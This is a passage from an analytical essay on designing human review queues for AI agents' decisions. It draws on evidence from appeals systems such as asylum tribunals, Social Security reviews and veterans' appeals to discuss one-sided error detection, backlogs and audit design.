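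Organisations can file disputes there too, and the Centre credits user groups with its busiest month. Their disputes probably explain much of the difference, because an organisation that monitors hate speech has a lasting reason to contest posts that an individual reader would ignore. About two-thirds of the left-up posts that the Centre's staff examined had been reported as hate speech. Only 45 involved fraud or scams, though the staff disagreed with the platform in 80% of those. Organised complainants can bring the neglected kind of error into a queue, but they select errors according to their own concerns.

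The Centre's figures also show how a default can distort an overturn rate. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user without seeing it. It did so in 72% of its decisions, mostly over suspended accounts. Counting those, users won 88% of the time, compared with 59% when someone reviewed the content. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from the largest platforms' reports that they lost 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025, but found for the user in only 39% of the complaints they decided themselves. Decisions by default may account for part of that gap. People filed only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms had decided. The Centre took 65 days on average, and platforms don't have to follow its decisions, so a harmful post may have reached most of its audience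 before anyone takes it down.

### How the prospect of an appeal changes the first decision

A reviewer who knows which decisions people will challenge may decide differently from the start. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a trial judge who favours neither side. The judge benefits if the case ends correctly, even if a higher court has to correct it, but faces extra work and embarrassment if the higher court reverses the judgment. The losing side chooses how hard to search for a mistake, and searching is easier for the side with more resources.

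If k is greater than δ, the judge leans towards the stronger side in close cases, because a weaker loser is less likely to get the judgment reversed. If k is less than δ, the judge leans towards the weaker side and relies on the stronger one to expose any mistake. The judge is neutral only if k equals δ. In one of Hübert's examples, searching costs the plaintiff nearly twice as much as the defendant. A judge for whom k is six times δ then rules for the plaintiff only if the plaintiff is more than 56% likely to be right, while a judge who doesn't mind reversals at all requires only about 30%.

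Both sides can appeal in Hübert's model. In the invoice queue, only a supplier whose invoice was blocked will object. Let q be the chance that an invoice is forged, and a the chance that a supplier with a valid invoice gets a block reversed. Approving is worth (1 − q)δ to the reviewer, because nobody challenges it. Blocking is worth qδ + (1 − q)a(δ − k). The reviewer therefore blocks only if

> q/(1 − q) > 1 − a + a × k/δ

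Suppose half of all wrong blocks are reversed, so a is 0.5. A reviewer who doesn't mind reversals blocks any invoice with more than a one-in-three chance of being forged. If a reversal hurts the reviewer as much as a correct outcome pleases them, the threshold rises to one in two. If it hurts three times as much, the threshold is two in three, and the reviewer pays some invoices that are probably forged. The formula treats both errors as equally bad, but fear of reversal would push reviewers towards approval however bad each error was.

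Appeals also affect how carefully judges work. In Hübert's model, judges who care little about reversals put in less effort than they would without appeals, because the loser will do the checking. Judges who care a lot generally put in more, although they can save some effort by leaning towards the stronger side. In the one-sided queue, even reviewers who strongly fear reversal have no extra reason to examine an invoice they already intend to pay, because nobody will contest the payment.

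Hübert's results are theoretical, and the one-sided version simplifies them, but they suggest that a company shouldn't judge reviewers by how many of their blocks it later reverses unless it also checks their approvals. If audits exposed wrong payments as often as suppliers exposed wrong blocks, and both counted equally against the reviewer, the threshold would return to one in two.

### Bringing the missing errors into the queue

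The largest established remedy is to review favourable decisions automatically. American law requires the Social Security Administration to check, before the decisions take effect, at least half of the disability claims that state offices approve. In fiscal 2024, reviewers checked 354,496 approvals, returned 4.1% to the state offices and expected 1.6%, or about 5,700, to become refusals, according to the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*.

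The agency expects only about 3,100 of those to remain refusals after appeal. Appeals would undo around 45% of the changes, either because the reviewer was wrong or because the claimant brought better evidence. A company that adds automatic review of approvals needs to offer an appeal to anyone who loses out as a result.

The programme, including a few thousand checks on people already receiving benefits, cost $74 million and will save an estimated $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, about $12 for every dollar spent. Each lasting change costs about $23,000 and saves about $290,000. The return is high because a wrong approval can lead to decades of payments. It is only about $3 per dollar for claims under Supplemental Security Income alone, which supports people with low incomes. The estimate leaves out any effect on the state officials. They may take more care when they know that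 half of their approvals will be checked, or they may refuse doubtful claims to avoid having them returned.

In the agency's reviews, about 0.9% of the approvals checked end in a lasting refusal. At that rate, the invoice company would spend about €340 on €3 reviews for each error corrected. The reviews would be worth the money for €1,000 invoices but not for €100 ones.

Some people harmed by a wrong decision don't complain either, often because they can't tell it was wrong. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely sees how an automated system treated the others. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that gives each hiring decision a bias score, so that reviewers can check the most suspicious ones without waiting for a request. The 5% of decisions with the highest scores included 55% of the harmed candidates, while a random 5% included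 about 6%. But the top 1% alone included half of the harmed candidates, so the next 4% added little, and 45% were outside the top 5%. After the first few hundred cases, a company might do better to use its remaining review time on cases chosen by a different signal or at random.

Hausman recommends that the immigration appeals board review randomly chosen cases as well as those that people appeal. The Social Security Administration's appeals council already does something similar. Hausman particularly suggests reviewing decisions on whether to postpone a hearing. These decisions are short, so the board could read many of them quickly, and it could correct wrong ones before an immigrant loses the chance to find a lawyer.

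Another option is to make appeals easier. At the time of Hausman's study, an immigrant applying for one kind of relief from deportation had to complete an eight-page form in English, pay $100 or request a waiver, and deliver copies to both the court and the government's lawyers. Hausman proposes translating the form, having the court share the copies, and ideally providing lawyers at public expense.

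Without such help, appeals can mostly benefit people who are already well placed. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property-tax assessments after a reform of the algorithm that produced them, and finds that both the use of appeals and the resulting reductions rise steeply with property value. Appeals could therefore undo part of what the reform did for owners of cheaper homes.

Making appeals easier can correct more errors while lowering the share of appeals that succeed. If the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal rose from 11.5% to 25%, and the share of appeals that succeeded fell from 80.7% to 60%, insurers would overturn 15% of all refusals instead of 9%, but would have to handle more than twice as many appeals. Easier appeals don't correct wrong approvals.

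Whichever remedy a company chooses, complaints will tend to displace checks of approved payments, because suppliers phone again when a complaint is late and nobody phones about an overdue check. The company can reserve reviewer hours for those checks, as it can for low-priority cases. Suppose 40% of suppliers' complaints are justified, and each wrong refusal costs €10. A reviewer who handles ten complaints an hour prevents €40 of harm on average. If 1% of approved payments are forged and each costs €1,000, checking ten approvals an hour while the money is still recoverable prevents €100 on average. An hour of checking approvals therefore prevents two and a half times as much harm as an hour of handling complaints, even though 99 checks in 100 find nothing.

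### When a one-sided queue is the right choice

A one-sided queue can be sensible when one error is much worse than the other. In American criminal law, for example, a convicted defendant can appeal, but prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal. This rule is meant to protect the innocent, even though it means some guilty people will go free.

Whether the invoice company should do the same depends on the costs of the two errors. By Chow's rule, a €3 review is worthwhile when the risk of error is above 30% for a refusal that would cost €10 if wrong, or above 0.3% for a €1,000 payment. Suppliers know the invoices best, so their complaints are a free way to choose which refusals to review. If 40% of the refusals they complain about are wrong but only 5% of the others are, the company should review the first group and leave the other refusals alone. It should also check many approvals without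 waiting for anyone to object.

The company can also train the agent to account for this asymmetry. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) shows that an algorithm can learn to make sound yes-or-no decisions when one error is worse than the other, if its training gives more weight to the worse one. An invoice agent trained to treat wrong payments as worse would refuse more doubtful invoices, so it would pay fewer forgeries but also refuse more valid invoices. More of its errors would then be ones people complain about, which are easier to correct. At the correction rates in the opening example, a wrong refusal has a 72% chance of being put right and a wrong payment only 2%.

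But this shifts the work of finding errors onto the people who suffer from them, and according to the Medicare figures, most people who are refused don't appeal. The burden may also fall on those least able to carry it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* describes systems that predict child abuse using types of data that are more available for poor families. Because missing a child in danger is so terrible, agencies accept a relatively large number of false predictions of abuse, and those fall mainly on the families with the most data. Anyone who chooses a one-sided queue should therefore count the neglected errors from time to time and find out who they affect, since a rare and minor error can become common or serious without anyone complaining.

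## What to do when the queue is overloaded

Suppose a fault in the review software stops the invoice company's seven reviewers for three hours and 20 minutes. At 60 proposals an hour, 200 are waiting when they return. The company extends the time limits on those 200 and wants to know how long it will take to catch up. That depends on spare capacity:

> time to clear a backlog = waiting cases ÷ (cμ − λ)

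If seven reviewers finish 70 cases an hour while 60 new ones arrive, a backlog of 200 cases shrinks by ten an hour and takes 20 hours to clear. Eight reviewers would need ten hours. With seven, there is so little spare capacity that ordinary variation in arrivals and review times could easily change the 20 hours to 15 or 25. If arrivals rise to 66 an hour, seven reviewers need 50 hours, and at 70 the backlog stops shrinking.

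If reviewers take the oldest cases first, new proposals will initially wait nearly three hours and expire. It is better to put the 200 backlogged cases on a separate list and work on them only when no new proposal is waiting. The backlog still takes 20 hours to clear, but only about 8% of reviews of new proposals start late, compared with the usual 5%.

The company can also speed up the queue in four ways. In the table, we assume that the agents make 160 proposals an hour and escalate 60 of them.

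| Move | Time to clear 200 cases | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 hours | – |
| Add an eighth reviewer | 10 hours | Ten hours of a trained person's time |
| Cut reviews from six minutes to five | 8 hours 20 minutes | Reviewers miss 17.4% of errors instead of 14.5% |
| Escalate 50 proposals an hour instead of 60 | 10 hours | About 100 decisions take effect unreviewed |
| Stop the agents | 2 hours 50 minutes | About 170 proposals that need review are held back |

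The miss rates come from the assumed curve used earlier. If 5% of escalated proposals are wrong, shorter reviews let through about one additional error before the backlog is gone. If 2% of the 100 least risky proposals are wrong, raising the threshold lets through nearly two errors. Either increase is small for a single bad day, but the errors add up if the company is overloaded every day.

Stopping the agents delays proposals that will still need review. If the agents submit all 170 held proposals when they restart, most of the backlog returns. The pause saves reviewers' time only if some of that work turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, it helps only by keeping proposals from expiring while they wait, provided their time limits start at submission.

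### When the AI gets worse

The four moves assume that the AI is as reliable as usual. Overload is more dangerous when the AI is making more mistakes than usual, because more of its decisions need a review. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models this situation with a system that switches at random between states in which the AI is more or less reliable. In a worse state, a decision with the same risk score is more likely to be wrong. The software takes the current state and the length of the queue as inputs and applies the queue-aware rule described earlier, which compares the expected loss from an unreviewed decision with the price of a review plus the loss from delaying other cases.

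Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold for this rule rises or stays the same as the backlog grows, and falls or stays the same as reliability falls. The software escalates less when the threshold is higher.

The second result needs an additional assumption, because falling reliability has two effects. Suppose an error costs €1,000, a review costs €3 and the delay to other cases costs €5. The software then escalates proposals with a risk score of at least 0.8%. If reliability falls so that the true risk is twice the score, the threshold drops to 0.4%. But many more escalations are now likely, which raises the cost of delay. If that cost rises to €9, the threshold is 0.6%, still below the original 0.8%. If it rises above €13, the threshold exceeds 0.8%, and the fall in reliability leads the software to escalate fewer cases.

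Wang and Rachev rule this out by assuming that the added loss from errors is at least as large as the added cost of delay, which they consider typical when errors cause very large losses. This is a strong condition because it must hold for every risk score and queue length. In their simulation, errors on a task with a risk score of zero cause no loss in either state, so the condition fails if lower reliability raises the cost of delay even slightly. The thresholds they computed still fell, so the result may hold even where the proof doesn't apply.

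### The point where no threshold works

Wang and Rachev's capacity theorem is the most useful one for designing a queue. An organisation decides how much expected harm from unreviewed decisions it can accept. This limit sets the minimum number of cases that people must review in each state. If the average of those minimums, weighted by how long each state lasts, is below the reviewers' capacity, some threshold keeps the system safe and the queue finite. If the average is above capacity, no threshold can do both.

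Suppose the invoice company has to review at least 50 proposals an hour when its agents work normally and 110 when they are unreliable. If they are unreliable 20% of the time, the required average is 62 an hour, which seven reviewers can handle. If they are unreliable 40% of the time, it rises to 74, which is more than seven reviewers can handle, and the company has to either let the queue keep growing or accept unsafe decisions.

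Because the theorem uses a long-run average, it is too lenient for a queue with a hard time limit. Even in the 20% case, the backlog grows by 40 cases an hour whenever the agents are unreliable. After five hours, 200 cases are waiting, and the reviewers need ten hours of normal operation to clear them. With a 15-minute limit, many of those cases expire long before then. The company therefore needs enough reviewers to keep up during the worst state, which means at least 12 for 110 cases an hour.

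A review team that can't call in five more people at short notice has to cut the agents' output. Seven reviewers can handle 60 escalations with 5% of reviews starting late, so if there are 110, output has to fall by about 45%. Wang and Rachev similarly conclude that any overloaded business must hire or turn work away.

The company doesn't have to cut all of the agents' work equally. If 20 of the 60 escalations an hour are payments to new bank accounts, pausing only those payments removes a third of the reviewers' work while stopping an eighth of the agents' proposals. Agents that protect something, such as the one that disconnects compromised servers, generally shouldn't be paused. The company should decide in advance what triggers the slowdown and who can lift it, because a manager facing complaints from suppliers will be tempted to raise the threshold instead. It should restart the agents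 gradually, once the queue is well below the level that triggered the cut, or they will keep stopping and starting.

The numerical evidence is weaker than the theorems. Wang and Rachev simulated content moderation with ten posts arriving each minute and five reviewers. They give the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, although five people checking 1.2 each can do only six. The reviewers can't check every post at either rate.

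| Rule | Average cost | Average cases with reviewers or waiting | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and to reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Taking reliability into account lowered the total cost by only 3.5% but cut severe errors by almost half. The much larger gap between the fixed threshold and the other rules is hard to trust, because a better fixed threshold would surely have used the reviewers more. With an average of 0.22 cases in the system, Little's law implies that the fixed rule sent them about 3% of posts, and they were idle nearly all the time.

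The simulated AI also recovered after five minutes on average. Wang and Rachev note that retraining a real system can take from hours to weeks, and no queue can absorb a problem for that long. Their model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire, and that software detects a drop in reliability immediately. A real company would let errors through before it detected the drop, then overload its reviewers, who make more mistakes under pressure.

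### Clearing Britain's asylum backlog

Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, combined hiring with faster reviews. Around 132,000 applications were waiting for a first decision at the end of 2022, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog*. That December, the government promised to clear within a year the claims made before a new law took effect in June 2022. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) reports that the Home Office made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022. By the end of 2023, the government declared that older backlog cleared.

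The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) reports that the Home Office hired more than 800 decision-makers in about nine months without testing them for the skills the job requires. The department also shortened their training and limited interviews to two hours.

The Home Office gained less capacity from hiring than the number of new staff would suggest. Managers told the National Audit Office that new staff took seven months on average to become fully effective, and the inspectors found that people typically left after about 11 months. A typical leaver therefore did about four months of fully effective work. A plan to clear a backlog with new reviewers should count their capacity only from the day they are competent, and subtract the time experienced colleagues spend training them.

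The interview limit led to more repeat interviews. Before the limit, 2.1% of interviews had to be followed by another, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. If a further interview takes as long as the first, the limit saves time only if it shortens interviews by more than 13%. Some further interviews continued one that had run out of time. Others were held because the first was inadequate, and in February 2025 poor practice in the first interview caused up to three-quarters of those. The Home Office says it has allowed up to three hours where necessary since November 2024, but more than 80% of decision-makers still told the inspectors they didn't have enough time.

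The Home Office's own specialists check a random sample of decisions, which gives some idea of how many were wrong.

| Period | Decisions checked | Satisfactory | Serious errors, outcome probably right | Outcome probably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

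The last column includes some serious failures on safeguarding and security even when the outcome was right. The target is 75% satisfactory, which the Home Office met in some quarters between July 2019 and December 2020, so quality was clearly worse during the clearance than three years before. It has only partly recovered. The inspectors give no earlier figure for wrong outcomes, so we can't tell whether a larger share of people got one. The number of wrong outcomes almost certainly rose, because the number of decisions did. At the rate in the first row, the nearly 76,000 decisions in the second half of 2023 would include about 5,000 with the wrong outcome.

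Even these figures are uncertain. For the last period, the Home Office calculated a satisfactory rate of 62%, while the inspectors calculated 54% from the same records. When senior caseworkers assessed the specialists' work on decisions, they found only 38% of it satisfactory.

Most of the worry about the clearance has been about wrong refusals, but there are signs of wrong grants too. In the late summer of 2025, a Home Office team checked 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 were probably wrong because they lacked enough evidence. The check was small, and the 37 people may well have been refugees whose caseworkers asked too few questions. Nobody appeals a grant, so only a check like this could have found the problem.

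### The backlog moves to the appeals tribunal

In asylum appeals, the Home Office corresponds to the AI in Wang and Rachev's model, because it makes the decisions that tribunal judges have to review. In 2023 it made them much faster and with more errors than a few years earlier, while the number of judges hardly changed. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in the 2022–23 financial year to over 29,000 in 2023–24, according to the inspectors.

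At the end of June 2026, 90,341 asylum appeals were open, more than 17 times as many as at the start of the decade (Jones, *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*, 2026). The queue for a first decision has fallen to 41,000 (Home Office, *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts*, 2026). Together, the two queues are about as long as the first-decision queue alone was at the end of 2022. The comparison is loose, since one figure may count people and the other counts cases, but a large part of the backlog has clearly moved from first decisions to appeals.

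The clearance is only one cause. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, compares recent appeals with those of about a decade ago. It attributes roughly two-thirds of the upward pressure to a rise in asylum claims and one-third to the Home Office deciding them faster. The tribunal would have needed about 35% more capacity over four years to stop its immigration and asylum backlog from growing.

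The immigration and asylum tribunal is now much further behind. In April to June 2026, it received 22,000 appeals of all kinds and closed 17,000, leaving 156,000 open, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At those rates, the backlog would never clear. To clear it in two years at the current rate of arrivals, the tribunal would have to close 41,500 cases a quarter, about two and a half times as many as it does now. Arrivals have started to fall and the number of cases closed has risen 30% over the past year, both of which will help.

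If hurried decisions had led to many more wrongful refusals, a growing share of appeals should have succeeded. The opposite happened. Between 45% and 50% succeeded in most years from 2019, according to IFS, and 40% did in 2025. This is some evidence against a collapse in the accuracy of refusals, but three things weaken it:

- The Home Office withdraws some refusals before a judge sees them. In 2024, 74% of those its review unit withdrew were wrong or partly flawed, and none of them counts as a successful appeal.
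- An appeal can succeed because of the wait. The National Audit Office points out that a person may establish a life in Britain in the meantime, or conditions in their home country may change.
- The mix of applicants changes. The share of Syrians granted asylum fell from 98% to 10%, as reported in EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026), so appeals from before and after that change aren't comparable.

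The clearance thus shortened the first queue, lengthened the second and lowered the standard of the work. The Home Office quadrupled its output without being able to see which decisions judges were overturning, because a change of computer systems had stopped it from sending appeal results back to its decision-makers. This is partly why it is unknown whether the clearance raised the share of wrong refusals.

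GMIAU's *decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026) describes the government's next step, a 24-week deadline for the tribunal to decide certain appeals, including those of people in government-funded asylum accommodation. The deadline has applied since 12 August 2026. Asylum appeals closed in the spring had taken 72 weeks on average. Unless the tribunal's capacity grows, meeting the deadline for one group means a longer wait for everyone else. Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable* warns that lawyers may turn down late cases because they can't prepare them in time. EIN reported that a parliamentary committee concluded the wider reforms are unlikely to bring lasting reductions in backlogs without joint planning.

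Another way to protect an overloaded tribunal is to require another review before an appeal. Since 2013, for most British social security benefits, people who are refused have had to ask the benefits department to reconsider before they can appeal. IFS estimates that, without this step, the tribunal might receive at least three times as many cases about the main disability benefit. But in 2025–26 the department upheld 74% of the decisions it reconsidered, and 56% of the people it turned down went no further. Of those who appealed, 65% won. Some who gave up probably had weak cases and others were probably tired or ill, but the figures don't show how many were in each group. A company that made suppliers complain twice would also get a shorter queue, but it wouldn't know how many of the abandoned complaints were about real errors.

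### Faster immigration appeals in the United States

In 2002 the US Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of more than 50,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions. It let a single member decide most appeals instead of a panel of three, often with a one-line order that gave no reasons. It also cut the Board from 23 positions to 11. The backlog shrank, but the number of cases that went on to the federal courts rose from fewer than 2,000 a year to about 12,000 by 2005.

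The Board's larger number of decisions doesn't fully explain the increase, because the share of decisions that people took to court also rose, from about 5% to about 25%. People who receive no reasons have little cause to believe that anybody read their file, although they could also have gone to court to delay deportation.

Some of the judges who received these cases thought the Board's work had become unacceptable. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago noted that it had reversed the Board at least in part in 40% of 136 cases over the previous year, compared with 18% in other civil cases involving the government. This is good evidence that the Board made many errors in the cases that reached that court. It doesn't show that the Board had become less accurate, because a different and much larger group of people was now going to court, and single members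 may have made the same mistakes that panels had made before. The streamlining certainly moved work to a more expensive stage.

The Justice Department has recently returned to the idea. It cut the Board from 28 members to 15 in April 2025. In February 2026 it published a rule that would make dismissal the default unless most permanent members voted to hear an appeal, and advocacy groups challenged it in court. Under such a rule, a dismissal would not show whether the original decision was right, so the Board could clear its backlog without correcting any errors.

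Quotas put the same pressure on individual judges. From October 2018, the Justice Department expected each immigration judge to complete 700 cases a year and to have fewer than 15% sent back on appeal. By the time it dropped the quota in 2021, the immigration courts' backlog had grown from under 800,000 cases to more than 1.4 million. New cases and the pandemic explain much of that growth, so it doesn't prove that quotas fail to raise output. The 15% limit was meant to protect quality, but it counted only errors that somebody appealed. Hausman's study of earlier cases suggests that a judge who decides quickly may receive fewer appeals because people haven't found a lawyer.

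### Social Security's hearing backlog

Better evidence that targets raise output comes from the US Social Security Administration. *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019) describes the agency's appeals office, which Ray and Sklar helped to run. When the agency suspended numerical targets in 1990, the output of the office's analysts fell from 1.8 cases a day to 1.4. It rose to 2.0 when targets returned in 1992, and fell to about 1.75 when they ended again in 1994. Coincidence is less likely because output changed with the targets each time, but the figures come from one author's memory.

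The office later introduced targets that gave more time for complicated work. Between fiscal 2009 and 2017, completed cases per employee rose from 94 to 161, but the agency changed staffing at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the targets alone. These figures also include all finished cases, whether or not the decisions were right. The patent examiners granted more weak patents when they had less time, which suggests that counting finished cases isn't enough. Ray and Sklar also recommend checking quality and giving staff direct feedback.

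The stage before the appeals office had a much larger backlog. The number of people waiting for a disability hearing rose from 357,564 in 1993 to 1,114,079 in 2016, and some offices took more than 1,000 days. Ray and Sklar blame recessions, an ageing population, court rulings, new laws, too few staff and falling productivity. An agency controls only some of these causes, but a company that runs AI agents controls how much work they create.

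The agency defines its hearing backlog as the cases beyond those it expects to process within 270 days. An AI review queue could use the same kind of definition. If seven reviewers together finish 70 cases an hour and must start each case within 15 minutes, about 17 waiting cases are normal work and any beyond that are backlog.

The hearing backlog fell sharply after 2016, but by the mid-2020s more than a million people were waiting for an initial decision, the first stage of the process. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (April 2025) called the agency's backlog unprecedented. The hearing backlog may have fallen partly because fewer people had got far enough to request a hearing. We can't tell how much of the drop came from better work without following the same claims through every stage.

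### The harm of waiting

There is a strong case for faster decisions because waiting also does harm. Ray and Sklar describe disability applicants who lose their homes, cars or health insurance while they wait. Trying to work during that time may weaken their claim, but not working may make it hard to find a job if the agency turns them down.

Delay can also make a case harder to decide or change its outcome. Medical records pile up, so each file takes longer to read. Some applicants reach an age, such as 55, at which the rules become more generous, so the agency awards a benefit it would have refused earlier. If review times rise in a review queue, the service rate falls just when the backlog is largest, and the clearing-time formula underestimates how long the backlog will take to clear.

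The British government makes a similar argument about asylum. It says hotels for asylum seekers cost £9 million a day at their peak, and that faster decisions have helped cut asylum spending by £1 billion. According to the National Audit Office, the government spent about £3.4 billion on housing and supporting asylum seekers in 2024–25, and about £102 million on appeals.

Those figures also support adding reviewers instead of shortening reviews. If 35% more appeals capacity cost 35% more money, it would cost about £36 million a year, or 1% of the housing bill. Recruitment is another obstacle, since the Ministry of Justice has struggled to find judges. But where delay costs 30 times as much as review, an organisation should keep enough trained reviewers that they are sometimes idle, and hire them before a backlog forms.

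### Procedures too fast to be fair

Courts have set some limits on speed. Britain used to detain certain asylum seekers and hear their appeals on a "fast track". They had two working days to appeal a refusal, and the hearing normally followed within another five. In *Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal struck down these rules because the timetable was so tight that a significant number of people would inevitably have no fair chance to present their case. Judges could move a case out of the fast track, but the court found this safeguard insufficient, partly because lawyers had little time to discover what evidence was missing.

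The ruling concerned the system as a whole, so it didn't make every fast decision wrong. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held in *TN (Vietnam)* that decisions under an earlier version of the rules were not automatically void, and that people had to show the procedure had been unfair in their own case. Similarly, an organisation that discovers its reviews were too hurried knows that some of the decisions are unsound, but has to reopen them to learn which.

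The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *I.M. v. France* (2012). A detained Sudanese man had five days, instead of the usual 21, to prepare his first asylum application, in French and with little help. The court found that although remedies existed in theory, he had no effective way to argue that deportation would endanger him.

These cases are about the time people had to prepare, whereas nobody is working on a British asylum appeal for most of the 72 weeks it now takes. Cutting that idle time doesn't make a procedure less fair. A 24-week limit leaves far more time than the old fast track did, but it could still be unfair in the same way if the tribunal spends 20 of those weeks finding a judge and leaves the lawyer four. The invoice company could make the same mistake by giving a supplier ten minutes to prove an invoice is genuine because the proposal had already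 waited an hour for a reviewer. It should ask for the evidence as soon as the proposal joins the queue, so that the supplier can prepare while the case is waiting.

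## Measuring whether review corrects errors

A company can hire enough reviewers, give them enough time and clear its backlog without learning whether the reviews correct errors. For years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals didn't know whether its random quality checks corrected errors. Researchers then found that the checks had made no measurable difference.

### A randomised test of quality review

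Between 2003 and 2016, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random for "quality review" by full-time staff attorneys. An attorney who found a legal error wrote the judge a memo, so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions sent back by the court above the Board. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader et al., 2019) used internal records on nearly 600,000 cases to compare the decisions the attorneys had checked with the rest. It found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

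Because the selection was random, any difference in later appeals beyond chance would have to come from the review. The groups were also large enough to detect a small difference. If the attorneys checked 30,000 decisions (5% of 600,000) and veterans appealed 8% of them, chance alone would move that 8% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way.

The experiment tested the programme as the Board ran it, and a more demanding review might have done better. Suppose the court sends back 6% of all decisions, and the attorneys find errors in 6% of the drafts they check. If those drafts are no more likely than others to be sent back, correcting them all perfectly would lower the share sent back only to about 5.6%. A sample of 30,000 is barely large enough to detect a change that small. The result could therefore mean that the corrections made no difference to the court, or that the attorneys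 flagged too few of the drafts that the court would later send back.

The comparison also can't detect benefits that reached every case. If judges wrote more carefully because any draft might be picked for review, checked and unchecked decisions would improve together. A large hidden improvement seems unlikely, since Hennings reports that the court's high rate of returns has hardly changed in nearly two decades. To measure this kind of effect, a company could randomly switch review on and off for whole teams or weeks instead of picking single cases.

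### How the accuracy score worked against corrections

Ho and colleagues conclude from the Board's internal records that the programme was ineffective by design, because the Board also used it to produce an "accuracy rate", the share of checked drafts without errors. Recording errors lowered that rate, so overlooking them kept it higher. For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that its accuracy was between 91% and 95%, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR. David Ames, a co-author of the study who once ran the quality office, says in the article that talented attorneys spent their time producing an essentially arbitrary number.

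This explanation is plausible, but it rests on documents, interviews and the experience of people who worked there, not on the random selection. The experiment shows only that the programme had no measurable effect.

The score depended on which errors the Board counted. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the Board was including format errors that would never lead the court to send a decision back. Without them, the accuracy rate for fiscal 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87%. The Board later stopped counting any errors that couldn't lead to a reversal or a return. That change was reasonable, but it would have raised the 2001 score without improving any decisions.

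The Board also didn't know what happened to the errors it found. Curda (2023), a GAO director, told a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits* that judges could ignore the attorneys' memos and that the Board didn't track whether judges corrected the errors before the decision went out. The Board has since required judges to answer each memo in writing. They rejected 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, which still lists the recommendation as open until the Board provides evidence of the new procedure. Accepting a memo doesn't mean the judge fixed the decision, and neither shows that the veteran got a better result.

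Even if judges fixed every error the attorneys found, most errors would remain. In fiscal 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the Board's newer appeals system. Curda estimates that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions under the system contained at least one error. Correcting all 144 drafts would have fixed 6% to 9% of the decisions with errors. To correct more, an organisation has to apply what it learns from an audit to the cases it didn't check.

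### Two error rates for the same Board

In fiscal 2024 the Board's attorneys found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, according to its annual report, as cited by Hennings. One decision can contain several errors, so they found errors in at most 4.4% of the decisions. Yet between fiscal 2020 and 2022, the court returned about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

Part of the gap comes from selection. The attorneys check a random sample, whereas the court sees only decisions that veterans appealed. Veterans appeal 8–9% of the Board's decisions, and the court sends back 80% of those, or only about 7% of all decisions. As with Medicare refusals, the overturn rate doesn't show how many of the unappealed decisions are wrong.

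Selection can't explain all of it, because the two standards also lead to different results for the same decisions. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in decisions that both had examined. The court sent back three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had called free of errors. The attorneys record only errors that the Board considers "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief have to agree on each one. The court returns decisions that the Board hasn't explained adequately, and inadequate explanation makes up about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for returns.

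The Board argues that it makes fewer mistakes than the court's figure suggests. Most returns come from an agreement between the veteran's side and the department's lawyers. A clerk approves the agreement without a judge examining the case, and the Board says that these agreements often have nothing to do with the quality of its decision. Court officials told GAO that the agreements generally include an admission that the department made an error or that more information is needed. The court reverses outright only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

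The Board's error rate is therefore about 4% if an error means an undebatable mistake, about 80% if it means an appealed decision that comes back, and less than 0.4% if it means an outcome that the court reverses. A company needs to choose its definition of an error before its first audit. If the invoice agent rightly refuses an invoice but gives the wrong reason, the outcome is correct, but the supplier may spend a week fixing the wrong document. Wrong outcomes and wrong reasons are therefore worth recording separately.

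### What an audit has to cover

To calculate its correction rate, the invoice company has to audit both proposals that employees reviewed and proposals that took effect without review. It could take a random sample from each group every month and scale up the results.

| | Proposals | Wrong proposals | Corrected in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 9,600 | 480 | 360 |
| Not reviewed | 16,000 | 160 | 0 |
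| All | 25,600 | 640 | 360 |

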